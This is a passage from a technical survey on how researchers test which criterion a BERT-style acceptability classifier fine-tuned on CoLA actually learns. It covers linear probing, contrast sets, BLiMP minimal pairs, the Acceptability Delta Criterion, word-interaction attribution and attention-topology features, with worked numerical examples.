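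The experiments were all on images. In one, networks learned to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, then were tested on brown bears and polar bears. The table shows average accuracy over six ordinary tests and ten tests with a distribution shift.

| Method | Ordinary tests | Tests with a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
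| Train the output layer, then fine-tune everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network beat training only the output layer on ordinary tests, but did worse on eight of the ten shifted tests, where the data differed from the training data. The two exceptions were test sets designed to resemble the training data closely. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone. Full fine-tuning did better in one experiment with a weaker pretrained network, which is consistent with their theory.

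They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features in the animal pictures. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of image and 0.0167 for new kinds. Training the output layer first reduced these to 0.0011 and 0.0009. Without that step, features moved more for familiar images than for new ones, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features for entirely new directions do not move at all. In a real network, new inputs share most of their properties with familiar ones, so the updates change the features of both. The same is probably true of sentences, since a sentence with ellipsis still contains ordinary words and phrases.

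*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the analysis to text. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 datasets, including CoLA, and report that training the output layer first improved results on both familiar and shifted data. But their tests on shifted data concerned sentiment, so the results do not show whether the method helps with new acceptability violations.

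Tomihari and Sato found a second reason why the features move less. Training the output layer alone makes its weights much larger, so a small change in the features can then change the scores a lot. On one small inference dataset, the overall size of these weights (the norm) rose from 0.8 to 31. Large weights can make a classifier overconfident, but rescaling its scores afterwards largely corrects this.

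*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* reports that, for BERT on language inference, training the output layer first made the barriers between runs much lower and removed the clear clusters. The runs became more alike, but their accuracy on the HANS word-overlap pairs changed only slightly, so they were not much better at resisting the shortcut.

Whether the method would help on CoLA depends on how well the pretrained features capture acceptability. Li and Kim's simple probes did only moderately better than guessing on decoder models, though a stronger probe or a BERT-type encoder might do better. If no simple output layer can predict acceptability well from the frozen vectors, fine-tuning has to change the encoder substantially, whatever the starting point.

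Yang and Park found signs of this trade-off in their artificial world. Networks whose weights changed most during ordinary fine-tuning tended to generalise worst. When Yang and Park limited how quickly the vectors could change, the networks with poor vectors could no longer learn even the familiar questions well. Without that limit, these networks had reshaped their vectors to fit the training data, and their high scores on familiar questions had hidden the problem.

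### What fine-tuning on CoLA changes inside the encoder

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues looked for such changes in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020). They trained linear probes on each encoder's vectors before and after fine-tuning on CoLA. The three probing tasks were to detect swapped neighbouring words, a noun or verb that did not fit the meaning of the sentence, and joined clauses in the wrong order.

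The largest gains were on swapped words in the upper half of the network, and they depended on which vectors the probe used. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for layers 7 to 12.

| Encoder | Swapped words, front token only | Swapped words, average of all tokens | Misfit word, average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −0.29 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −0.55 |
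| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −1.40 |

Fine-tuning made the front token's vector, which the output layer uses, more informative about word order, but most of that information was already present in the other tokens' vectors. Probes on the average of all token vectors before fine-tuning did about as well as probes on the front token's vector after it. Mosbach and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the encoders learned anything new about syntax.

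The encoders' attention patterns support this explanation. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CoLA, its front token attended to a wider range of words in the last three layers. The change was much smaller when Mosbach and colleagues had the output layer use the average of all tokens instead of the front token. Fine-tuning thus seems to have gathered existing information where the output layer could use it, which fits the earlier finding that CoLA's labels mostly teach a classifier to use what the encoder already contains.

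Fine-tuning on CoLA also did less damage than fine-tuning on film reviews. After training on reviews, probes on the first token in the upper layers were 4.6 to 7.2 points less accurate at detecting swapped words. Both kinds of training made the encoders worse at predicting hidden words, but training on reviews had the larger effect. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information was gone or had only become harder for a linear probe to extract.

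These results do not rule out the kind of distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe. A new probe can adapt to the vectors that fine-tuning produced, but the classifier's output layer is fixed by the time it is tested on a new sentence type. A probe may therefore succeed on sentences where the output layer fails. The gain on swapped words is also ambiguous because, as with the shuffled sentences, a model could achieve it just by detecting odd sequences of neighbouring words.

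## Testing the learned criterion with new sentences

The most direct way to find out which rule a fine-tuned classifier applies is to write new sentences on which the intended criterion and the likely alternatives give different answers, and record which sentences the classifier accepts. A probe can't show which rule the classifier applies, because it only measures what information the encoder's vectors hold.

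### Designing the test

A careful test has five steps.

1. Write down the intended rule and its rivals, with the answer each would give on every planned type of sentence. The table of questions about what John fried was a small example. Doing this before seeing any results prevents researchers from inventing an explanation afterwards.
2. Hold out whole constructions. To test ellipsis, remove every training sentence with ellipsis, acceptable or not, fine-tune again, and test on both kinds. A second classifier, trained after removing the same number of random sentences, shows how much of any loss comes from having less data. The encoder has still met ellipsis in its pretraining text, so the test is whether labels for other constructions carry over to this one.
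3. Cross acceptability with each suspected cue. For every cue, the test needs acceptable and unacceptable sentences that have it, and acceptable and unacceptable sentences that lack it.
4. Ask several native speakers to judge the new sentences without telling them the intended labels.
5. Repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds and report the spread, since the 100 BERTs tested on HANS differed widely despite nearly equal ordinary scores.

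The third step is the one that ordinary test sets lack, since they contain few sentences on which cue and label conflict.

### A worked example with sentence length

Suppose researchers suspect that a classifier is more likely to label short sentences acceptable. They write 800 new sentences, 200 for each combination of length and acceptability, and get these hypothetical results.

| | Example | Accepted | Correct |
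|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, short | The guests were leaving. | 95% | 95% |
| Acceptable, long | The guests were leaving the hotel by the river early on Friday morning. | 60% | 60% |
| Unacceptable, short | \*The guests was leaving. | 70% | 30% |
| Unacceptable, long | \*The guests was leaving the hotel by the river early on Friday morning. | 15% | 85% |

The classifier averages 90% accuracy on short acceptable sentences and long unacceptable ones, where length and label agree. It averages 45% on long acceptable sentences and short unacceptable ones, where they conflict. The intended rule would score 100% on both halves, while a rule that accepts every short sentence and rejects every long one would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. If length and label agreed in nine out of ten sentences of an ordinary test set, this classifier would score 85.5% on it, which is high enough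 to hide the problem.

The same four figures can be used to compare the effects of length and acceptability. The classifier accepts 82.5% of the short sentences and 37.5% of the long ones, a difference of 45 percentage points. It accepts 77.5% of the acceptable sentences and 42.5% of the unacceptable ones, a difference of 35 points. The classifier is therefore sensitive to the violation as well as to length.

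Each of these effects is half of a sum and difference of the four acceptance rates $p_i$, so both have the same standard error:

$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.5 points for each effect, or 39.5 to 50.5 points for length and 29.5 to 40.5 for acceptability. The claim that length matters more is much less secure, because the difference between the two effects has a wider interval, from 0.7 to 19.3 points. That difference equals the difference between two cells, 70% − 60% = 10 points.

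These intervals assume that the 200 sentences in a cell are independent, but sentences built from the same template are not. If each cell came from 20 templates with ten sentences each, and the classifier always treated those ten alike, the effective number of sentences would be 20. The intervals would then be about three times as wide. Length would still have a clear effect, at 45 ± 17 points, but it would no longer be clear that this effect is larger than that of acceptability. The intervals also apply to only one trained classifier. If ten seeds gave an average length effect of 45 points with a standard deviation of 12, the 95% interval for the average over seeds would be about 36 to 54.

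The difficulty of spotting violations in long sentences can't explain why acceptance of the acceptable sentences falls from 95% to 60%, because those sentences contain no violations. The added phrases could explain it, if the classifier rejects sentences because of phrases like "by the river" rather than because of length. Lengthening the sentences in several unrelated ways would help separate the effect of length from the effect of particular phrases. People also tend to give long and complex sentences lower ratings, so the researchers should compare the classifier's 35-point fall with the fall among human judges of the same sentences.

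### Contrast sets

Writing 800 sentences from scratch gives researchers full control, but the results may not apply to the kind of sentence in the original data. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes starting from real test examples instead. An expert slightly edits an example, usually reversing its correct label but keeping most accidental properties of the text. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set.

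For acceptability, a set might look like this:

- The key to the cabinets is on the table.
- \*The key to the cabinets are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- \*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A classifier that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get all four sentences wrong, while one that accepted everything would get two right. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report consistency, the share of sets in which every answer is correct.

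They built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, none of them about acceptability. Most examples took one to three minutes to write. The figures below are percentages from four of the ten. The parsing task is to decide which word a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to.

| Task | Network | Original examples | Altered examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
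| Arguments for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Parsing | A parser using ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

People did about as well on altered film reviews (93.9%) as on original ones (94.3%), so the altered reviews were not simply harder.

Consistency falls as sets get larger even if the mistakes are random, so it is easy to misread. A classifier with 85% accuracy and independent errors would get all of a four-sentence set right only 52% of the time. For the film reviews, where each set has two members, independent errors would give about 79%, almost exactly what BERT achieved. For the parser they would give about 30%, but its consistency was 17.3%, so its mistakes were not independent. It tended to give the same answer to both versions, getting one right and the other wrong, and Gardner and colleagues conclude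 that it was mostly relying on which words occurred together.

They also point out that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure proves that the classifier doesn't follow the intended rule near that example, but the classifier could also succeed by following a different rule that the expert didn't think of.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

The smallest contrast set is a minimal pair. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 of them, 1,000 for each of 67 contrasts in English grammar, grouped into 12 phenomena. A program generated the pairs by filling templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item or in word order. A language model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

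BLiMP uses pairs of sentences and needs no classifier trained on CoLA. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues designed it this way because a CoLA score cannot separate what an encoder learned in pretraining from what it learned from the labels. Researchers can still test a fine-tuned classifier on such pairs by checking which sentence it gives the higher probability of being acceptable.

The table compares GPT-2 with a model that predicts each word from the previous four and with individual people. All figures are percentages.

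| Phenomenon | Five-word sequences | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of reflexives | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Agreement of "this", "those" and the like with nouns | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | 36.9 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Words like "ever" and "any" | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot leave) | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
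| All 12 phenomena | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The good result on ellipsis doesn't show that a model can handle the sluicing and gapping articles on which AlMarri's BERT did so badly, because BLiMP tested only a narrow range of ellipsis. Ellipsis normally makes a sentence shorter, but BLiMP required the sentences in each pair to be the same length, which left room only for special cases such as "Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few."

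Matching a pair of sentences on a cue such as length also prevents the test from showing whether the classifier uses that cue, because the cue affects both scores equally. Suppose the classifier in the worked example computes a score by adding a fixed amount for acceptability, a fixed amount for shortness and some amount for the words that the two sentences share. It would rank every pair of equal length correctly, although it labels only 67.5% of the 800 sentences correctly. To detect its preference for short sentences, researchers would have to pair a long acceptable sentence with a short unacceptable one.

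### Human judges

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues had 20 people judge each of five sentence pairs per contrast, and dropped two contrasts because the majority disagreed with too many of the labels. In the remaining contrasts, the majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) reused these judgements to ask how many judges are enough and whether language models could do the judging instead. In 19 of 348 pairs, at most half of the judges had chosen the intended sentence. Tang and Qu repeatedly drew small panels from the judges and compared each panel's majority choice with that of the remaining judges.

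| Who checks the pairs | Agreement with the other judges | Doubtful pairs found | Share of flagged pairs that were doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Language models choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |

Adding judges mainly reduces false alarms. Even five people miss more than half of the doubtful pairs, many of which are presumably borderline. The language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, nearly always chose the intended sentence. They therefore agreed with the majority very often but missed most of the pairs whose labels people rejected.

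Their false alarms also tended to fall on pairs that smaller models more often got wrong. Tang and Qu also had models rate each sentence separately, and used Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings as a filter. Among English and Quebec French pairs that people supported, ten smaller language models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs the filter flagged than on the rest. Deleting all flagged pairs raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting random pairs did not change it. Screening with a language model thus removes many of the sentences that would have exposed a failure. The ten were decoder models without CoLA training, but the same risk is plausible for encoders because they learn from similar text.

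### Why ranking a pair is easier than judging one sentence

Consider two invented pairs with the following log-probabilities from a language model.

| | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, about an everyday event | −20 | −24 |
| Pair 2, about an unusual event | −40 | −45 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly. But no cut-off separates the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones, because an unacceptable sentence scores −24 and an acceptable one scores only −40. Even the best cut-off gets one of the four sentences wrong.

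Hu and colleagues give a formal account. They treat the probability of a sentence as depending on the message $m$ that a speaker wants to express and on whether the speaker makes a grammatical error. For an acceptable sentence $s$ and an unacceptable version $s'$ that differs by one error, their assumptions lead to

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

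where $\epsilon$ is the small probability of an error and $A$ is roughly constant. In the difference between the two, $\log P(m)$ cancels out and only the cost of the error remains. When someone judges a single sentence by its probability, nothing cancels the message, and messages differ in probability far more than errors do.

To measure how well a score $f$ separates sentences without choosing a cut-off, researchers compare every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one, not just with its partner. The share of comparisons that the acceptable sentence wins, with ties counting half, is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). With $n_+$ acceptable and $n_-$ unacceptable sentences and no ties, it is

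$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{s \in P}\sum_{s' \in N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(s) > f(s')\big)$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the two groups. In the invented example, the model wins three of four comparisons, for an AUC of 0.75, although its accuracy on pairs is 100%. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

Real models show the same gap. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, but their AUC on pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after the researchers adjusted for length and word frequency. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, applied both measures to the same Dutch sentences. Llama-3.1-8B ranked 84% of the pairs correctly but had an AUC of only 0.62. A linear probe on the same model's vectors ranked fewer pairs correctly (77%) but had a higher AUC (0.65), so which method looks better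 can depend on the measure.

The same logic applies to a fine-tuned classifier, even though it does not estimate the probability of a sentence. Any effect of the words, topic or length on its score cancels when the two sentences in a pair share them. A pair test doesn't check whether the classifier's cut-off is in the right place, which matters when it judges sentences one at a time.

Pair accuracy and MCC both ignore the size of the differences between scores. In *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, Niu and Penn (2020) discuss an experiment on reflexive pronouns in which one model, tested with "herself", and another, tested with "themselves", both had 100% accuracy, although the second clearly made better predictions. The accuracy compared average scores within small groups of sentences, so a few large differences could hide smaller ones in the wrong direction. Niu and Penn recommend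 the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no label and a continuous score. Over all the groups together, it was 0.25 for the first model and 0.73 for the second.

### LI-Adger and the Acceptability Delta Criterion

In *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, Vázquez Martínez (2021) goes further and requires a model to match the size of the difference in acceptability that people perceive. The test uses the LI-Adger dataset, which combines two sets of sentences that linguists had already tested on large groups of speakers. One has 300 sentence types, in 150 contrasting pairs, from *Linguistic Inquiry* articles published between 2001 and 2010. The other has 219 types from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. The linguists wrote eight versions of each type by hand, with different words and plausible meanings, for a total of more than 4,100 sentences. The matching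 versions form 2,365 minimal pairs.

The speakers used magnitude estimation, in which a person gives each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence. Each article sentence type had 104 participants and each textbook type had 40. Their ratings, and the scores of the model under test, are then converted to z-scores, meaning the number of standard deviations above or below the average. For pair $i$, let $h_{i,1}$ and $h_{i,2}$ be the human z-scores of the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence, and $z_{i,1}$ and $z_{i,2}$ those of the model. The two differences, or deltas, are

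$$\Delta h_i = h_{i,1} - h_{i,2}, \qquad \Delta lm_i = z_{i,1} - z_{i,2}$$

The model meets the Acceptability Delta Criterion on the pair if two conditions hold:

$$\text{sign}(\Delta h_i) = \text{sign}(\Delta lm_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\Delta h_i - \Delta lm_i| < \delta$$

The model must prefer the same sentence as people do, and by a similar amount. The tolerance $\delta$ for the difference between the two amounts is 0.5 in the strict version. If $\delta$ is very large, only the direction of the preference matters, and the criterion becomes an ordinary pair test that uses human ratings in place of the linguists' labels.

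Two sentence pairs show how the criterion works. People rated "John tried to win" 2.32 standard deviations above "\*John tried himself to win". A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, also scored the first higher, but only by 0.63. It passes the ordinary pair test but fails the criterion, even with a tolerance of 1. People rated "Sarah counted the change accurately" just 0.02 above "\*Sarah accurately counted the change", while the trigram model scored the second 0.16 higher. The two deltas are very close, but the model fails because their signs differ. That seems too harsh, since the ratings from 104 people could easily have favored the second sentence by 0.02 instead.

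Vázquez Martínez tested three versions of BERT, both as published and after fine-tuning on CoLA. The untuned versions have no acceptability output, so their score for a sentence $s$ with words $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ comes from hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of recovering it:

$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid \text{all other words in } s)$$

The trigram model was trained on the British National Corpus. One of its two versions adjusts the score by subtracting each word's overall log-frequency and dividing by sentence length. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

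| Model | Ordinary pair test | Criterion, δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, untuned | 85.2 | 36.4 | 63.1 | 84.9 |
| BERT large, untuned | 86.6 | 37.8 | 65.8 | 85.9 |
| BERT large with capitals, untuned | 87.1 | 37.6 | 66.1 | 86.8 |
| BERT base, CoLA | 91.5 | 28.6 | 53.8 | 90.2 |
| BERT large, CoLA | 91.7 | 31.1 | 56.4 | 90.7 |
| BERT large with capitals, CoLA | 93.6 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
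| Trigram, adjusted | 75.3 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 74.4 |
| Trigram, raw probability | 67.1 | 16.5 | 32.9 | 66.8 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA improved the ranking of pairs by 5 to 7 points but lowered the score on the strict criterion by about the same amount, to roughly the level of the trigram model. Vázquez Martínez concludes from the trigram model's 75.3% on pairs that either a model of three-word sequences captures three quarters of syntax or ranking pairs is too easy a test. Three quarters is a slight overstatement, because guessing already scores 50%, and a model that could rank half of the pairs and guessed the rest would also score 75%. But even half is a lot for a model that cannot relate words more than two places apart, so a high pair score is weak evidence that a network uses sentence structure.

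### Overlap with the training data

Adger's textbook is also one of the 17 publications behind CoLA's training data, and it supplied about 10% of the in-domain sentences. The fine-tuned BERTs had therefore probably seen many of the textbook's sentence types with their labels, although the LI-Adger versions use different words. For those types, the test measures whether a classifier can apply a label it has learned to the same construction with new words, not whether it can judge new constructions.

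This overlap could explain some of the gain in ranking, so the 93.6% figure does not measure performance on unfamiliar sentence types. It does not explain the loss on the strict criterion, since familiarity should help there too. Separate results for the article sentences, which make up 1,200 of the pairs, would show how much the overlap matters, but the published figures combine both parts.

Another reason for caution is that Vázquez Martínez fine-tuned each version with 10 or 20 seeds but tested only the run with the best CoLA score. Readers therefore cannot tell from the table whether differences of two or three points between fine-tuned BERTs exceed the ordinary variation between runs.

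### Saturated confidences

The second objection is that the criterion needs a graded score, but the training loss on CoLA's yes-or-no labels pushes a classifier to be as confident as possible. Vázquez Martínez reports that the fine-tuned BERTs almost always gave one of the two labels a probability above 90%. After conversion to z-scores, the large cased model's scores for most of the published example sentences were near 0.73 or −1.40.

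The difference between two such sentences is either close to 0 or close to 2.13. With a tolerance of 0.5, a pair can pass only if the human difference is very small or lies between about 1.6 and 2.6. If people rate one sentence one standard deviation above the other, the classifier fails whether or not it detects the violation. The scoring formula adds to the problem because it multiplies the probability of the chosen label by 1 or −1, so a rise in the probability of "acceptable" from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the score from −0.51 to 0.51.

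Part of the loss may thus come from expressing the classifier's output as a probability, not from what the classifier has learned. Before the softmax, its scores can still separate a clear case from a very clear one. Log-odds of 3 and 6, for example, become probabilities of 0.953 and 0.998, which are almost the same. Using the log-odds would leave every ranking unchanged and might raise the score on the criterion considerably. Vázquez Martínez mentions that such outputs need calibration before they can count as true confidences, but had no method for calibrating them.

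Saturation does not explain every failure on the strict criterion. The same BERT scored "Paul flew to Ireland and Laura sailed to Greece" at 0.7331 and "\*Paul flew Ireland and Laura sailed to Greece" at 0.7320. It passes the ordinary pair test by about 0.001 but confidently accepts both sentences. Accepting the second is a real mistake that an acceptability classifier would make in use, and only the strict criterion reveals it.

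The untuned BERTs' better result fits other evidence that pretrained encoders can track degrees of acceptability. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that BERT and a similar network, XLNet, reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 with average human ratings of single sentences from other data. On LI-Adger, untuned BERT's deltas correlated with the human deltas at only 0.38 to 0.39. The two figures measure different things, because a delta leaves out whatever the two sentences in a pair share.

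### The 2023 follow-up and a reply

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, raised the same doubt about BLiMP. They wrote one simple rule for each of its 67 contrasts, using only the order or presence of particular words. For subject-verb agreement, for instance, the rule can match the verb to the first noun, because no template puts another noun before the subject. The rules chose the right sentence in 84.35% of pairs on average, slightly more than GPT-2, and were perfect on 14 contrasts. The comparison favours the rules, since the researchers knew the right answers and could choose a different rule for each contrast. The result shows that shallow rules could solve much of BLiMP, but it doesn't show that any network uses them.

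They also used the eight versions of each sentence type in LI-Adger. If a score reflects structure, it should be similar for all eight. Human ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.288 within a type. For the pretrained networks, which had no CoLA training, the average ranged from 0.451 to 0.554, so their scores depended more on word choice. However, low variation alone is weak evidence that a score reflects structure, because the trigram model's raw probabilities varied by only 0.331.

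The human figure also allows a rough estimate of how hard the strict criterion is to meet. Suppose a model knew the average human rating of every sentence type but nothing about the effect of particular words. If ratings vary independently and normally around those averages, the differences between the model's deltas and the human ones would have a standard deviation of $0.288\sqrt{2} \approx 0.41$, and about 78% of pairs would fall within the tolerance of 0.5. The scores of 29% to 38% are far below that, so human variation of this size cannot account for most of the failures.

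Hu and colleagues respond directly to the 2023 paper. They argue that loosely matched pairs can make a model look worse than it is, because the probability of the message no longer cancels out. Their example of a bad pair matches a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". When they used sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* themselves, they dropped the quarter of the pairs with the largest differences in wording. In the remaining pairs, differences in log-probability correlated with differences in human ratings, but the correlation was weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning.

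The reply is persuasive for untuned models, whose only score is a probability. It is less persuasive for BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, which is meant to judge acceptability whatever the message and normally scores each sentence on its own. If such a classifier gives the unacceptable sentence in a loosely matched pair the higher score, that suggests its score depends on something other than acceptability.

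## Testing the learned criterion inside the network

Tests with new sentences can rule out a criterion but not confirm one, so researchers also look inside the network to see which words it combines, how its attention is distributed and what information its vectors hold. This can reveal an unsuspected cue or narrow down the possible rules. It can also mislead, because most of these methods find properties that correlate with the network's output, and only an intervention can show that the output depends on them.

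### Interactions between words

Attribution methods divide a classifier's score for a sentence among its words. For grammar, pairs of words matter more than single words. "Friends" and "has" are each fine alone, but together they make "\*My friends has to go" unacceptable. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) compares several methods for measuring interactions between words.

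The input is a trained classifier and a sentence. The method replaces some words with a neutral substitute, such as an all-zero vector, and records how the score changes. The simplest version, group ablation, replaces two words at once:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = v(x) - v(x_{\setminus ij})$$

Here $v(x)$ is the score of the whole sentence and $v(x_{\setminus ij})$ is the score with words $i$ and $j$ replaced. The result mixes the joint effect of the two words with their separate effects. Subtracting the separate effects leaves the interaction:

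$$I_{ij} = v(x) - v(x_{\setminus i}) - v(x_{\setminus j}) + v(x_{\setminus ij})$$

Suppose two classifiers both give "\*My friends has to go" a score of −2, where a negative score means rejection. Classifier A penalizes the combination of "friends" and "has", while classifier B penalizes "has" in any sentence.

| Words replaced | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| "friends" | 1 | −2 |
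| "has" | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Group ablation gives −3 for both classifiers. The interaction is −3 for A and 0 for B, so only the interaction distinguishes a classifier that checks agreement from one that penalizes a single word. The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages the interaction over every way of keeping or replacing the other words. The number of combinations doubles with each added word, so the exact calculation is practical only for short sentences.

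Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether the methods find the rule a network uses by applying them to networks whose rule they knew. They trained small networks on artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes on training or test strings. In one language, a string is well formed if its first two symbols are identical, so those two symbols should interact most strongly. In another, the strings are nested brackets such as "[()]", and each bracket should interact most with its partner. A method scores 1 if the expected interaction always ranks highest, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

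Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on CoLA, which had an in-domain MCC of 0.697. Nobody knows what rule this network follows, so they used a parser's analysis as the standard. In "Bo read the book", for example, "book" depends on "read", so the two words should interact strongly. The table gives each method's range of scores across the different replacements for missing words. The third method, integrated Hessians, uses second derivatives of the network's output.

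| Method | Identical symbols | Brackets | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49–1.00 | 0.68–1.00 | 0.49–0.76 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70–1.00 | 0.56–1.00 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.31–1.00 | 0.59–0.84 | 0.52–0.58 |

The same method could recover the rule perfectly or miss it, depending on the substitute. The best substitute for brackets was the other type of bracket, which has no equivalent in English. The all-zero vector did badly on brackets but gave some of the best scores on CoLA. Success on an artificial language therefore doesn't show which settings to trust for English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem.

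The CoLA scores are well above chance for several settings, but they are weak evidence about the criterion. English words often stand next to the word they depend on, so a network that only combined neighbouring words would probably beat chance too. The test also covered only about 60% of the in-domain development sentences, none longer than 14 tokens. Most importantly, the match between interactions and sentence structure correlated at only 0.14 with the network's acceptability prediction. Jumelet and Zuidema leave open whether the methods failed on English or the network used less of this structure than they expected.

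The replacement step has the same weakness as the word deletions by Ethayarajh and colleagues, because removing a word can change whether the sentence is acceptable.

### The shape of attention

Cherniavskii and colleagues used BERT's attention weights, which describe how much each token draws on every other token. BERT has 144 attention heads, each with its own set of weights. For each head, they treated the tokens as points and the weights as links between them. They removed the links below a threshold, counted the remaining links, loops and separate groups, and repeated this at several thresholds. These counts are topological features, which describe the shape of the network.

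One of the simplest features is 1 minus the average weight of the strongest set of links that joins all the tokens without forming a loop. If four tokens are joined by links of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7 and the feature's value is 0.3. Cherniavskii and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict acceptability from such features. The table compares this classifier with BERT's own output layer.

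| Classifier | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, output layer | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Frozen BERT, all attention features | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, output layer | 0.580 | 0.536 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, average link strength | 0.635 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, all attention features | 0.725 | 0.565 |

The frozen BERT's attention already contained a good deal of information about acceptability, and this information was equally useful on familiar and new sources. After fine-tuning, the attention features raised the score by 0.145 on familiar sources but by only 0.029 on new ones. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the familiar sources.

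The large in-domain gain also limits what we can learn about BERT's criterion from the features. The logistic regression outperforms BERT's output layer, so it can't be applying the same rule. The gain shows that the attention weights hold information that the output layer used badly or not at all.

The features also discard much of the information needed to apply a grammatical rule. The average link strength, for example, doesn't record which words are connected. It can be the same for a head that links each word to the next and one that links every word to the final token, so it can't by itself show that a classifier matched a verb to its subject. Some of the other features depend directly on the number of tokens, which Cherniavskii and colleagues found influenced their classifier. The diagnostic itself can therefore introduce sentence length, a suspected cue, into the classifier's input.

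In a separate test on BLiMP, they used the attention patterns of RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, to choose the acceptable sentence in each pair. A selected group of heads was right 88.9% of the time, about the same as people, while a vote of all 144 heads reached 74.3%. But they had used labelled pairs to select the best heads. The high accuracy shows that those heads carry information about the contrasts. Testing whether RoBERTa's own predictions depend on those heads would require changing the heads and measuring the effect.

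### Proposing cues and editing them out

UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, does include an intervention, although it changes the text and not the network's internal state. Its input is a fine-tuned classifier and a sample of 5,000 training examples. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence.
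2. UNMASK runs the programs on the sample and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of it.
3. It looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier gives them the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of the text without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the answer.
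5. UNMASK compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit.

A pattern counts as a cue that the classifier uses if the average drop in this probability is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum. The output is a list of these cues with the size of each effect.

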